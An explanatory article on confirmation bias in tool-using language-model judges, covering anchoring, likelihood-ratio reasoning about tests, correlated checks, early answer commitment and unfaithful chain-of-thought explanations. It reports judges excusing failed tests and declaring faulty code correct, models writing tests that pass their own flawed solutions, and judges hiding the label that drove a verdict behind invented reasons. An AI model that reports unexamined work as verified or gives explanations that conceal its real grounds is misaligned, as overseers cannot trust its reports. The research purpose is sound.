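# Confirmation bias in how language-model judges design queries and tests

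## What does it mean for a judge to check its verdict in a biased way?

A language-model judge is a large language model that decides whether a piece of work is correct or good. The work, called the candidate, may be an answer to a question, a computer program, or a log of an AI agent's actions during a task. Developers turned to judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic scores, many of which count the words an output shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended tasks. Developers use the verdicts to compare models, to filter training data, and to reward models in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns to produce whatever earns a high score (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*). A judge that errs in a consistent direction can therefore pass its error on to the models it grades.

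The simplest judges see only the task, the candidate, and perhaps a scoring guide or a reference answer. These often lack the evidence a verdict depends on. An agent may report that it copied a customer table into a new database, but the judge would have to inspect the database to confirm it. A medical answer may cite a dosage that changed after the judge's training ended. Developers therefore gave judges tools to gather more evidence. A check is any tool call a judge makes for this purpose, such as a web search, a test, a calculation, or a database query. The survey by You and colleagues found that code execution and search were the most common tools in a sample of 34 tool-using judges.

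Tools can make a judge considerably more accurate. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that chooses whether to use a fact-checker, a code runner or a math checker, runs the tools it chose, and then decides which of two answers is better. They tested it on pairs of long factual answers, one of which contained errors they had added. A GPT-4o judge with a bare prompt picked the right answer 63% of the time without tools and 81% with fact-checking. A more elaborate prompt, which among other things had the judge write its own answer first, reached 78% without tools and 80% with them, so tools helped much less when the baseline was stronger. The design also relies heavily on the model, because the fact-checker depends on the model's own reading of the search results and the code runner passes on only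 its final conclusion.

### One judging run

A judge starts by reading the task and the candidate. By then it may already have a provisional verdict, meaning the verdict it would give before running any check. It then chooses a check, reads the result, and either chooses another check or gives its final verdict. You et al. formalize this loop. The state $s_t$ is everything the judge has to go on at step $t$, so $s_0$ already contains the candidate. A policy $\pi$ picks the next check, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, and the outside world returns a result, $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$. An update $u$ adds that result to the state, giving $s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$. When the run ends at step $T$, a function $g$ turns the state into the verdict, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$.

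When the check is a test run or a database query, $\Omega$ is the only part of this loop that the judge's opinion cannot affect. In a judge that plans its own work, the same model picks the checks, reads the results, weighs them and decides when to stop. Some designs take part of this away from the model by fixing the list of checks or the number of rounds in advance.

### Confirmation bias, anchoring, rationalization

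In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the human evidence, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson (1998) defined the bias as "seeking or interpreting of evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs". He meant doing this unwittingly. A prosecutor who gathers only the evidence for guilt does so knowingly, whereas a person with confirmation bias builds a one-sided case while believing they are weighing the matter fairly. People do this to protect beliefs they care about, but Nickerson found it well documented among people with no stake in the answer too. This second form applies more easily to a language model because it doesn't require a wish to be proved right.

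A judge shows confirmation bias when it chooses evidence, interprets it, or stops looking for it in a way that favors a belief it already holds. This definition describes the judge's behavior and leaves open what happens inside the model. Acting on a hunch is not always biased. A judge that suspects a program of mishandling leap years should test leap years. It becomes biased when the hunch leads it to choose checks that the hunch would pass even if it were false.

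Anchoring is the pull of an earlier judgment or number on a later one, and it can happen without any search for evidence. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested for it by asking a model, in the role of a marketing manager, what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. In a second version, they first asked whether the manager meant to spend more than 87%. The 87 carries no information, so any systematic movement toward it is anchoring. They ran tests of this kind for 30 biases on 20 models, all now old, and found each bias in at least some of the models. A judge could run every check it should and still show anchoring, for instance if it first scores an answer 8 out of 10, then finds a serious fault and lowers the score only to 7.

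Rationalization is giving reasons for a conclusion reached on other grounds. It concerns a judge's written explanation, and it can accompany a correct or an incorrect verdict. Confirmation bias often produces similar-looking reports, but in confirmation bias the one-sided evidence helps keep the verdict in place, while in pure rationalization the verdict would have been the same with no evidence.

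### Where a leaning gets into the run

An invented example shows where a provisional verdict can bias a judge's checks. The task is to write a function that converts dates from day-first format, such as 15/03/2024, to year-first format, such as 2024-03-15, and rejects dates that do not exist. The candidate function wrongly treats the first number as the month whenever it is 12 or less, as in American usage, and as the day only when it is greater than 12. The judge looks over the code, finds it tidy, and leans toward "correct".

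The judge accordingly tries 15/03/2024, 20/07/2023 and 28/11/2022, and all three come out right. They would come out right with or without the fault, because no month has the number 15, 20 or 28. These are sensible dates to try, and the sort that come to mind when one pictures the function working.

A fourth ordinary date, 05/06/2023, comes back as 2023-05-06 instead of the correct 2023-06-05. The judge counts the test as passed on the grounds that the input is ambiguous and that putting the month first is a common convention. This reasoning would be valid if the task had not specified day-first order. Nickerson describes a similar bias in humans: people are more likely to discredit or explain away evidence against a view they hold than evidence for it. He cites work by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults interpreted identical evidence differently depending on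 whether it bore on a theory they favoured or one they did not.

After recording four tests as passed, the judge stops testing and reports that the function is correct. Another date of the same kind, such as 07/08/2023, would have shown that the odd output was no accident, and 31/02/2024 would have shown whether the function rejects impossible dates. A judge that expected to find a fault would probably have kept testing.

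Fixing one of these steps does little for the others. A judge that is given a list of awkward dates can still excuse the awkward outputs. Requiring it to write down the expected output before each test, such as "2023-06-05", makes those excuses much harder, but doesn't help with dates the judge never tries. A minimum number of tests keeps the judge from stopping too early, but it can reach that number using only dates from the second half of the month.

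Experiments on search agents, which answer questions by looking things up, support the idea that models go wrong at different steps. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave models up to eight tool calls to search and open documents. The models worked with small collections of fictional documents in which three supported the right answer to a question and three supported a wrong one. In some runs, the user said they believed the wrong answer but were not sure, and asked the model to check. GPT-5.6 Luna then failed mainly at retrieval, finding a document for the right answer in about 21% of runs, against 76% without the user's remark, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points. GLM-5 found and opened such documents about as often as before but failed mainly in how it used the evidence. Its accuracy fell by 21 points, and in a quarter of the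 runs in which it had opened a document for the right answer, it still appeared to adopt the user's answer.

Xiao and Yu then told some of the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for both Luna and GLM-5, but fell by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5, even though that model opened more of the contrary documents than before. The same instruction helped two models with different faults and hurt a third that had much the same fault as GLM-5. Getting contrary evidence in front of a model is therefore not enough. Xiao and Yu call these trials exploratory, and the search tool matched words, so a query containing the suggested name would return pages that agreed with it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), which gave tool-using judges a false verdict in advance, likewise argues that a search cut short, invented evidence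 and a misweighed result need different fixes.

### Why passed checks can mislead

A judge's opinion looks like a finding when four passed tests are listed beneath it. In the date example, though, three of the tests could not have exposed the fault, and the judge misread the fourth. A test is informative to the extent that its result would have been different had the candidate been wrong, and a list of passes doesn't show this. The list may also mislead the judge that compiled it. Nickerson reports a mock-jury study in which participants who used the evidence selectively to build one account of events were more confident in their decisions than those who tried to weigh both sides.

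*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) takes the worry further. It argues that when a model evaluates the kind of text that models generate, the justification is circular because one judgment supports another of the same kind, and that neither improving the model nor calibrating the judge can fix this. It also argues that passing a judgment through a tool gives it no extra warrant. That is right when the tool is itself a model giving an opinion, but it seems too strong when the tool executes code. If the judge in the example had written "2023-06-05" next to its fourth test, the mismatch would have come from the program, whatever the judge believed. The check is circular only to the extent that the judge's belief determines which results can appear and how they are interpreted.

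Current measurements are poorly suited to detecting biased checking. You et al. warn that a plan may target the wrong claim and that a judge may misinterpret a tool's output, so a verdict can look well supported when it is not. They point out that the standard benchmarks score the final answer and do not isolate planning, evidence-gathering or stopping. A judge that reaches the right verdict after four useless tests therefore scores the same as one that reaches it after four good ones.

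### The evidence, and the gap in it

The closest experiments each reproduce part of the judge's situation. In some, researchers give a judge a wrong verdict before it starts and test whether using its tools leads it to correct the verdict. These experiments use real judges and real checks, but the leaning comes from outside, and a judge that accepts the wrong verdict may be deferring to whoever supplied it. In others, models write tests after seeing faulty code. The influence then comes from the work being assessed, as in ordinary judging, but the model may not have reached any verdict before writing the tests. In rule-discovery games, which descend from a number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason set in 1960, the model forms its own hypothesis and chooses its own tests. These games are closer to judging in that respect than the other experiments, but they have no candidate to assess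 and their feedback needs little interpretation.

*Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorted the errors of four search systems on hard web questions, without planting any belief beforehand. It applied the label "confirmation bias" to runs where at least half of the queries pursued a wrong candidate after misleading early results. Between 6.7% and 9.7% of runs met this criterion. In the paper's example, the answer was a Kenyan actor, but the system kept searching for Filipina actresses. Some runs with this label may not show bias, because it can be reasonable to pursue a wrong lead when the early results point to it.

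The central question, whether a judge's own verdict shapes its queries and tests, is also the least studied. There is evidence that models form a verdict early. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models reasoning about moral cases often took a side within the first third of their analysis and that their later verification was often shallow, but those models had no tools to search for evidence. The closest test is a side condition in Xiao and Yu's study, which asked models to state an initial hypothesis in one sentence before searching. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9.5, and only the largest gain, by GLM-5, was statistically significant among the nine models compared. This might mean that models hold their own hypotheses more loosely than a user's. It might also mean very little, because the questions were about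 invented people and books, so a model's first hypothesis could hardly be more than a guess. A judge that has just read a whole program and found it convincing has much more reason to hold on to its verdict.

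## When does a check that agrees with the verdict count as evidence?

A passed test supports the claim that a program is correct only if correct programs pass it more often than wrong ones do. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often. It is the probability of a result if the candidate is right, divided by the probability of the same result if the candidate is wrong:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

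A likelihood ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely whether the candidate is right or wrong, so it gives the judge no evidence. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the candidate, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. A check is diagnostic if its result has a ratio far from 1 in either direction.

To update a belief with this ratio, the judge first writes the belief as odds, the probability that the candidate is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Bayes's theorem then gives new odds = old odds × $LR$.

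### A worked update

Suppose a judge has read a program and thinks there is a 0.70 probability that it is correct. The odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. The judge could run an ordinary test, using the sort of input the program's author surely had in mind. Suppose 99% of correct programs and 90% of wrong ones pass this test. (A correct program may occasionally fail, for instance because it runs out of time.) Or the judge could run a boundary test, using an input at the edge of what the program must handle. Suppose 99% of correct programs pass this one, but only 30% of wrong ones do. These figures are invented. A real judge would have to guess them, and its leaning toward a verdict could affect the guess.

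A pass on the ordinary test has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, which raises the odds from 2.33 to 2.57 and the probability to about 0.72. A pass on the boundary test has a ratio of 0.99/0.30 = 3.3, which raises the odds to 7.7 and the probability to about 0.885. Ten independent ordinary passes multiply the odds by $1.1^{10}$, or 2.59, and raise the probability only to about 0.86. The judge would need thirteen of them to exceed the effect of one boundary pass.

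A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. Failing an ordinary test has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, which cuts the judge's belief that the program is correct from 0.70 to 0.19. But across all the programs the judge might be facing, the test fails only 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 3.7% of the time.

The judge has to choose a test before it knows the result, so it needs a measure that averages over both outcomes. Expected information does this by asking how much uncertainty the test removes on average. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, in bits, is

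$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 0 when the answer is certain. At 0.70 it is 0.881 bits. The ordinary test leaves the judge at 0.72 with probability 0.963 and at 0.19 with probability 0.037, so the uncertainty that remains on average is

$$0.963 \times H(0.720) + 0.037 \times H(0.189) = 0.963 \times 0.856 + 0.037 \times 0.700 \approx 0.850$$

and the expected information is 0.881 − 0.850, about 0.03 bits. The boundary test passes with probability 0.783 and fails with probability 0.217, and a failure takes the belief down to 0.03:

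$$0.783 \times H(0.885) + 0.217 \times H(0.032) = 0.783 \times 0.515 + 0.217 \times 0.206 \approx 0.448$$

That gives 0.881 − 0.448, about 0.43 bits, or roughly fourteen times as much from one run of the program.

Averaged over its two outcomes, either test leaves the belief at 0.70. If the judge's starting beliefs are well calibrated, checking should not make it more confident on average. If checking reliably raises its confidence in its first verdict across many candidates, it is misreading its results or leaving some out.

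### A test with the wrong expected answer

All of this assumes that the test is right. Suppose instead that the judge misinterprets the task and writes a test with the wrong expected output. In the date example, the test might require 05/06/2023 to become 2023-05-06. A program based on the same misinterpretation passes, and a correct program usually fails. Say that 90% of wrong programs and 20% of correct ones pass.

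A pass now has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.90 = 0.22, so it should lower the belief that the program is correct from 0.70 to 0.34. The judge treats the test as a good one and instead raises its belief to 0.72, or to 0.885 if it takes this for a boundary test. A failure should raise the belief to 0.95, but the judge will take it as strong evidence of a fault and may reject a correct program.

This test provides about 0.33 bits of expected information, ten times as much as the ordinary one. It would be useful to someone who knew that the expected output was wrong, but that person would correct the output instead of running the test.

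Researchers call a test misguided if it passes on a faulty program and fails on the corrected version, and they have measured how often models write such tests. Invalid tests in general are common enough to matter. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three models, all now old, write 50 tests, with inputs and expected outputs, for each of a set of programming-contest problems. Only a small share of the tests agreed with a known correct solution. Solutions written by models still passed the models' own tests easily, as one would expect if the same misreading of a problem went into both the solution and the test.

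### Testing the cases that fit the hypothesis

Advising a judge to avoid checks it expects to come out in its favor is too simple, for reasons the psychologists Klayman and Ha (1987) gave in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They started from Wason's puzzle, in which people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and propose other triples to find out what the rule is. Many guess "increasing by 2", test triples such as 6, 8, 10, hear that they fit, and become sure. The rule is actually "any increasing numbers". Every triple that increases by 2 also fits that rule, so these tests can never expose the mistake. Testing 2, 4, 7 would expose it, because that triple fits the rule but doesn't increase by 2.

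If the guess is still "increasing by 2" but the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", the guess is too broad. Any triple that breaks the guess also breaks the true rule, so triples like 2, 4, 7 will always get the "no" that the guess predicts. Only a triple that fits the guess, such as 1, 3, 5, can get a surprising answer. Klayman and Ha call trying cases that fit the hypothesis the positive test strategy. In the experiments on language models, such cases are called compatible tests. The strategy is the only one that works when the hypothesis is broader than the truth, though it fails when the hypothesis is too narrow.

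A tester usually doesn't know which situation it is in. Klayman and Ha argue that compatible tests are still the better bet when the property is rare and the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really have it. Suppose a program that sorts names mishandles 20 names out of 1,000, and the judge suspects the 20 names that contain an accent. In fact, only 10 of those go wrong, along with 10 unaccented names. If the judge tries an accented name, it has a one-in-two chance of finding that its hypothesis is wrong. If it tries an unaccented one, the chance is 10 in 980, about 1%. The hypothesis wrongly includes as many names as it misses, but the wrongly included names are among only 20, while the missed ones are among 980. Klayman and Ha also show that noisy feedback changes little. The tester should still prefer the kind of test whose chance of contradicting the hypothesis is furthest above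 the unavoidable error rate.

When a judge checks a list, looking up the listed items can reveal wrong entries but not missing ones. Suppose a candidate is asked which planets have rings and answers "Saturn and Uranus". Looking up those two will only confirm that they have rings, however often the judge does it. To discover that Jupiter and Neptune are missing, the judge has to look up planets the candidate left out. If the candidate had answered "Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune and Venus", looking up the named planets would be the right strategy, because the judge would find that Venus has no rings.

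The claim "this program is correct" means that the program gives the right output on every input the task covers. If the claim is false, it is too broad, so every such input is a compatible test that could in principle refute it. Telling a judge to choose incompatible tests would make little sense, since there are no inputs on which a correct program should go wrong. The test dates 15/03/2024 and 05/06/2023 are both compatible tests, but they have different likelihood ratios.

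Klayman and Ha make a similar point about interviews. In experiments by Mark Snyder and William Swann, people who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert tended to choose questions such as what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give much the same answers to that question. Klayman and Ha see this as the problem, and they see nothing wrong with asking about extrovert traits.

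Rule-discovery experiments on language models often measure confirmation bias by the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, acknowledge that compatible testing need not be bias, but keep the measure because their hidden rules are generally broad. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, built their games so that a first guess would usually be too narrow. An automatic annotation of the games suggests they succeeded, since for 11 of 12 models the current hypothesis was narrower than the true rule in more than half of the test turns. A low ratio does mean poor testing in such games, but it would mean much less for a judge checking a program.

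A check is therefore not biased merely because it agrees with the verdict. The boundary pass agreed with the judge and was good evidence. Even a poor choice of checks doesn't distort the final belief if the judge weighs each result correctly. The psychologist Craig McKenzie makes this argument about people in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*. He reserves "confirmation bias" for testing or evaluation that systematically leaves someone too confident, and holds that one-sided testing is merely inefficient unless it is combined with a misreading of the results. A judge that runs three ordinary tests and multiplies its odds by 1.1 after each one ends at a probability of 0.76, having wasted some effort. If it treats them as boundary tests and multiplies by 3.3 each time, it ends at 0.99.

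People make a milder version of this error. McKenzie describes an experiment in which participants started from even odds and asked a question to test a hypothesis. A confirming answer should have raised their belief to 0.64, and they reported 0.62. A disconfirming answer should have lowered it to 0.17, but they reported 0.27. They weighed the weak confirmation about right but gave the strong disconfirmation too little weight, which biased them toward the hypothesis. Ordinary program tests are lopsided in the same way, since a pass is weak evidence that the program is correct and a failure is strong evidence that it isn't. A judge that gives the two roughly equal weight will therefore drift toward "correct".

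### Why ten passes from one model are worth less than ten

The figure of 0.86 for ten ordinary passes assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a wrong program that has passed nine tests is no more likely to pass the tenth than it was to pass the first. On that assumption, a wrong program passes all ten only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the time.

Tests that one model writes for one program are unlikely to behave like this, because the model reads the task the same way each time and has the same idea of which inputs are worth trying. In the date example, all ten of its dates could come from the second half of the month. In the extreme case, ordinary inputs always expose the faults in 10% of wrong programs and never reach the faults in the other 90%. Each test still passes 90% of wrong programs, but once a program passes the first test, the other nine add no evidence. If correct programs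 likewise pass all ten or none, the judge should stay at 0.72.

The truth will usually lie somewhere between 0.72 and 0.86. Ma and colleagues estimate such cases with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, which converts $n$ correlated observations into a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the observations. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten tests count as about 1.8 independent ones. The belief then reaches only about 0.735, and no number of further ordinary passes would raise it above about 0.74. These figures are rough because Kish's formula describes the precision of averages and only approximates the chance that a whole series of tests will pass.

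Measurements on real tests show the leveling-off that the formula predicts. Ma and colleagues ran randomly generated inputs on wrong programs submitted to the contest site AtCoder, taking the expected outputs from a correct solution. After 100 tests they had caught about 83% of the wrong programs, and further tests caught few more. The tests caught every wrong submission for only 22% of the problems. Since the inputs were random, a belief about any particular program cannot have caused these misses. A judge that picks its own inputs after forming a view could do worse.

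No study here measures $\rho$ between successive checks by a single judge. The nearest figures are for repeated outputs from one model. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) examined an automatic marker's mistakes on eight answers by a small model to the same math question. The mistakes had a correlation of 0.53, which makes eight answers worth about 1.7 independent ones. Xin warns that the correlation may partly reflect some questions being harder than others. But a judge that doesn't know whether it is facing an easily missed fault has to discount repeated passes whatever causes the correlation.

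*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two sources of error using Fermi problems, which ask for rough numerical estimates. A model's repeated answers to a question scattered independently around their average, so averaging removed the scatter. But the average itself was often wrong, and repetition could not fix that. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models.

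Using different models therefore helps, but less than using independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that one review by the same model plus one by a different model caught more planted errors than two reviews by the same model. That comparison is uncertain because the study treats its own same-model data as unverified.

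Changing the form of the check may also make it slightly less dependent on the verdict. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications and counted how often two wrong translations had the same wrong meaning. On one set of tasks, this happened in 25% of pairs written in a single formal language and 22% of pairs written in two different ones. On another set, the rates were 10% and 6%.

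## Do judges settle on a verdict before they check?

A judge's own verdict can bias its checks only if the judge has formed one before it runs them. Its written reasoning is poor evidence of when the verdict formed, because a model may lean toward an answer long before writing it down. Researchers have therefore asked models to answer without reasoning, stopped them partway through their reasoning and forced an answer, and trained small classifiers to predict the answer from a model's internal activity. Most of these experiments tested models on exam questions, so the results apply to judges only by analogy.

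### Answering at once

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated a model's belief about a multiple-choice question from the probability it gives each option when it has to answer immediately. The more the probability is concentrated on one option, the stronger the belief. They then had the model reason in writing and answer again. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all now old.

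Strong initial beliefs usually stayed the same after reasoning, whether they were right or wrong. Wan and colleagues looked most closely at Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, where a strong belief also went with shorter reasoning that explained the chosen option more and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. Mistral scored 71.1% on these questions when it answered immediately and 69.0% after reasoning. On algebra word problems, reasoning raised Mistral's score from 21.7% to 34.3% and OLMo2-7B's from 24.4% to 52.8%.

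Wan and colleagues attribute much of this difference to confirmation bias, which they expect to be worse on questions that rely on background knowledge. A simpler explanation is that algebra needs intermediate steps and common-sense questions mostly don't, so reasoning helps less with common-sense questions. Under either explanation, a judge that has to trace a program line by line should revise its first impression more often than one that rates the tone of a letter.

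Wan and colleagues also gave one model reasoning written by another, in cases where that reasoning supported an answer the first model did not favor. OLMo2-7B adopted the answer that Mistral's reasoning supported in 50% of cases when its own belief was strong and 78% when it was weak. With the roles reversed, the figures were 51% and 83%. This resembles what happens when a check contradicts a judge's verdict. However, under Bayes's theorem a confident model should also change its answer less readily, and they did not limit the comparison to cases where the other model's reasoning was right, so some of the resistance may have been justified.

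### Cutting the reasoning short

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stopped two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at various points in their reasoning and made them answer. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its activations (the network's internal numbers as it processes text). On general-knowledge questions that mostly need recall, both methods predicted the final answer well from the start. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. On graduate-level science questions, both methods began near chance and improved gradually.

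Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped in a single sentence. This happened 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the question set. Before the jump, gpt-oss-20b often favored a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69. After the jump, it often kept writing sentences that doubted or rechecked the final answer, but stopping it there gave the same answer.

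A judge's transcript could contain the same kind of empty rechecking. But the later text still had some effect. When Scalena and colleagues altered half the numbers in it, gpt-oss-20b changed its answer in 28% of runs, compared with 73% when they altered half the numbers in the earlier part. A real check, such as a query or test, also differs from rechecking in prose because it can bring in a fact the model did not have.

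Scalena and colleagues kept only the responses in which reasoning had helped, and dropped questions the model could answer correctly at once. Their results therefore show when the answer settles in cases where the model needed to reason, but not how often a model starts out with its final answer. Models seldom do so on arithmetic. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that two small Qwen 2.5 models, stopped after the first step of a grade-school math problem, already had the right answer in under 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

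Even a confident early answer can change. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would give the answer that is right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. The model then considered how the two versions differ, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to the right answer. If the model had been stopped just before that, it would have given a wrong answer with high confidence.

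### Predicting the answer from activations

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predicted the model's final answers to yes-or-no questions before it had written any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing would give 0.5. Shifting the activations in the direction the probe had identified changed some of the answers.

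Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models decide whether to call a tool, a decision that judges with tools also make. With two small reasoning models and two sets of tasks, they could predict the decision before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.9 every time. They then pushed the activations toward or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction of the push. A push derived from an unrelated true-or-false decision reversed none.

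The modified model's reasoning often justified the reversed decision. In one case, a user asked for a song to be played, but the only available tool set the volume. The unmodified model explained that it couldn't play songs, while the modified model decided that setting the volume to 100 was the right response and called the tool. If judges work the same way, they may sometimes decide whether to run a check before reasoning about whether they need one. That would be a different problem from settling on a verdict before checking, which these experiments do not test.

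*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. When the model reasoned first, a probe did little better than a text-based baseline through most of the reasoning, and its AUC reached 0.976 only at the end. When the same model answered without reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.997 before the model had written anything. Whether a model decides first can therefore depend on its setup, and a judge run without reasoning is more likely to start with a verdict.

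Probes can also mislead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model names several options while comparing them, so a probe may detect the name the model is about to write rather than its final answer. They tested this at points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong option. One probe predicted that name 96.6% of the time (23.4% by chance), while another predicted the final answer only 22.1% of the time (18.6% by chance). The problem does not affect every probe, since the final answer was easier to predict in a different setup with Qwen3-8B and general-knowledge questions. A judge's reasoning may well mention both "correct" and "incorrect" several times, so probes of judges could mislead in the same way.

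A successful probe also doesn't show that the model would give that answer if stopped. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, and adds that later computation may change a preference the model does hold early on. Forced answering is therefore the better measure of a judge's provisional verdict, because it records a verdict the judge actually gives.

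### Explanations that leave out the cause

Work on unfaithful explanations began with question answering. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models give plausible explanations that omit the feature of the prompt that drove the answer. Lanham and colleagues found in the same year that how far an answer depends on the written reasoning varies with the model and the task. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues found that, even without prompts designed to mislead them, models can give explanations containing reasoning they did not use to reach their answers. They call this implicit post-hoc rationalization. An unfaithful explanation does not prove that the model decided early, because a model can reach its answer during the reasoning and still describe the process wrongly.

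Judges do the same when researchers attach irrelevant labels to the candidates. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, choose the better of two answers to a question or the better of two stories, with 100 pairs of each. Each text came with a sentence giving either its supposed source, such as a human or a language model, or the year it was supposedly written. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% when the labels were swapped. For Gemini the figures were 58% and 42%. Both judges also tended to prefer texts labeled as human to texts labeled as coming from a language model, though some of these shifts were only a few points on 100 pairs.

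The judges never mentioned the labels in their explanations and instead credited qualities such as clarity and completeness. The required output format made them state their choice before giving a reason. The experiment therefore shows that judges rationalized their choices, but not that a judge with tools would go on to choose biased checks. A later section covers judges that receive a wrong verdict and can run checks on it.

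### Proof before preference

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) examined rationalization in judges in more detail and tested a way to reduce it. Five open models, all now old and with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries and chose the better one or called a tie. In most experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two human annotators called 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs ties, so a good judge should have called most pairs ties.

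The judges saw the pairs under five conditions. In "Blind", the summaries had no labels. In "Truth", labels correctly attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older extractive software, which builds summaries from sentences in the document. "Flip" reversed the labels, and "Placebo" attached credible-looking badges that carried no information. In "Reveal-After", the judge gave a verdict under the reversed labels, then saw the true ones and judged again. The texts stayed the same, so a judge that relied on the text alone would give the same verdict each time.

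Tapwal and colleagues measured how far labels moved verdicts with a score called label anchoring in outcomes (LAO). Let $L$ be the increase, compared with Blind, in the share of verdicts for the summary the label favors. Let $O$ be the increase for the other summary and $T$ the increase in ties, with any decrease counted as zero. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\text{LAO} = \frac{L}{L + O + T}$$

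For Gemma-2-9B with a prompt that listed criteria, true labels gave $L = 0.583$, $O = 0.042$ and $T = 0$, so LAO was 0.93. With the proposed remedy, $L$ was 0.005 and $O$ was 0.007, so LAO was 0.42, which suggests moderate anchoring even though the label's side gained only 5 verdicts in 1,000. $L$ is more informative here, and Tapwal and colleagues report it too.

In the remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting a passage to support each note, without giving a verdict. The notes are then locked so the judge can't edit them. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only these notes, and the scores decide the ranking. Tapwal and colleagues compared this method with a direct verdict and with a prompt that listed the four criteria but did not lock any evidence. The ranges below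 cover the five judges.

| Protocol | Ties per 1,000, no labels | Verdicts for the "language model" summary per 1,000, no labels | The same, true labels | Verdicts changed after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0 | 460–550 | 750–1,000 | 76–85% |
| Criteria listed | 710–840 | 97–206 | 660–920 | 76–82% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 824–937 | 34–93 | 39–90 | 5–22% |

Listing criteria gave no protection against labels, and it made judges more biased than a direct verdict did when Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. The altered summary gained 8 to 14 percentage points with listed criteria, compared with 4 to 11 with a direct verdict and at most 2 with Proof-Before-Preference. This may be because a list of criteria gives the judge more headings under which to defend a choice.

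After the label was revealed, judges that had already given a verdict reversed it in about four out of five cases. This is the closest these experiments come to testing whether early verdicts hold. A label is not evidence of a summary's quality, so the judges were wrong to reverse their verdicts because of it. The reversals show that judges don't always stick to an early verdict, and that they can change one too readily as well as too slowly.

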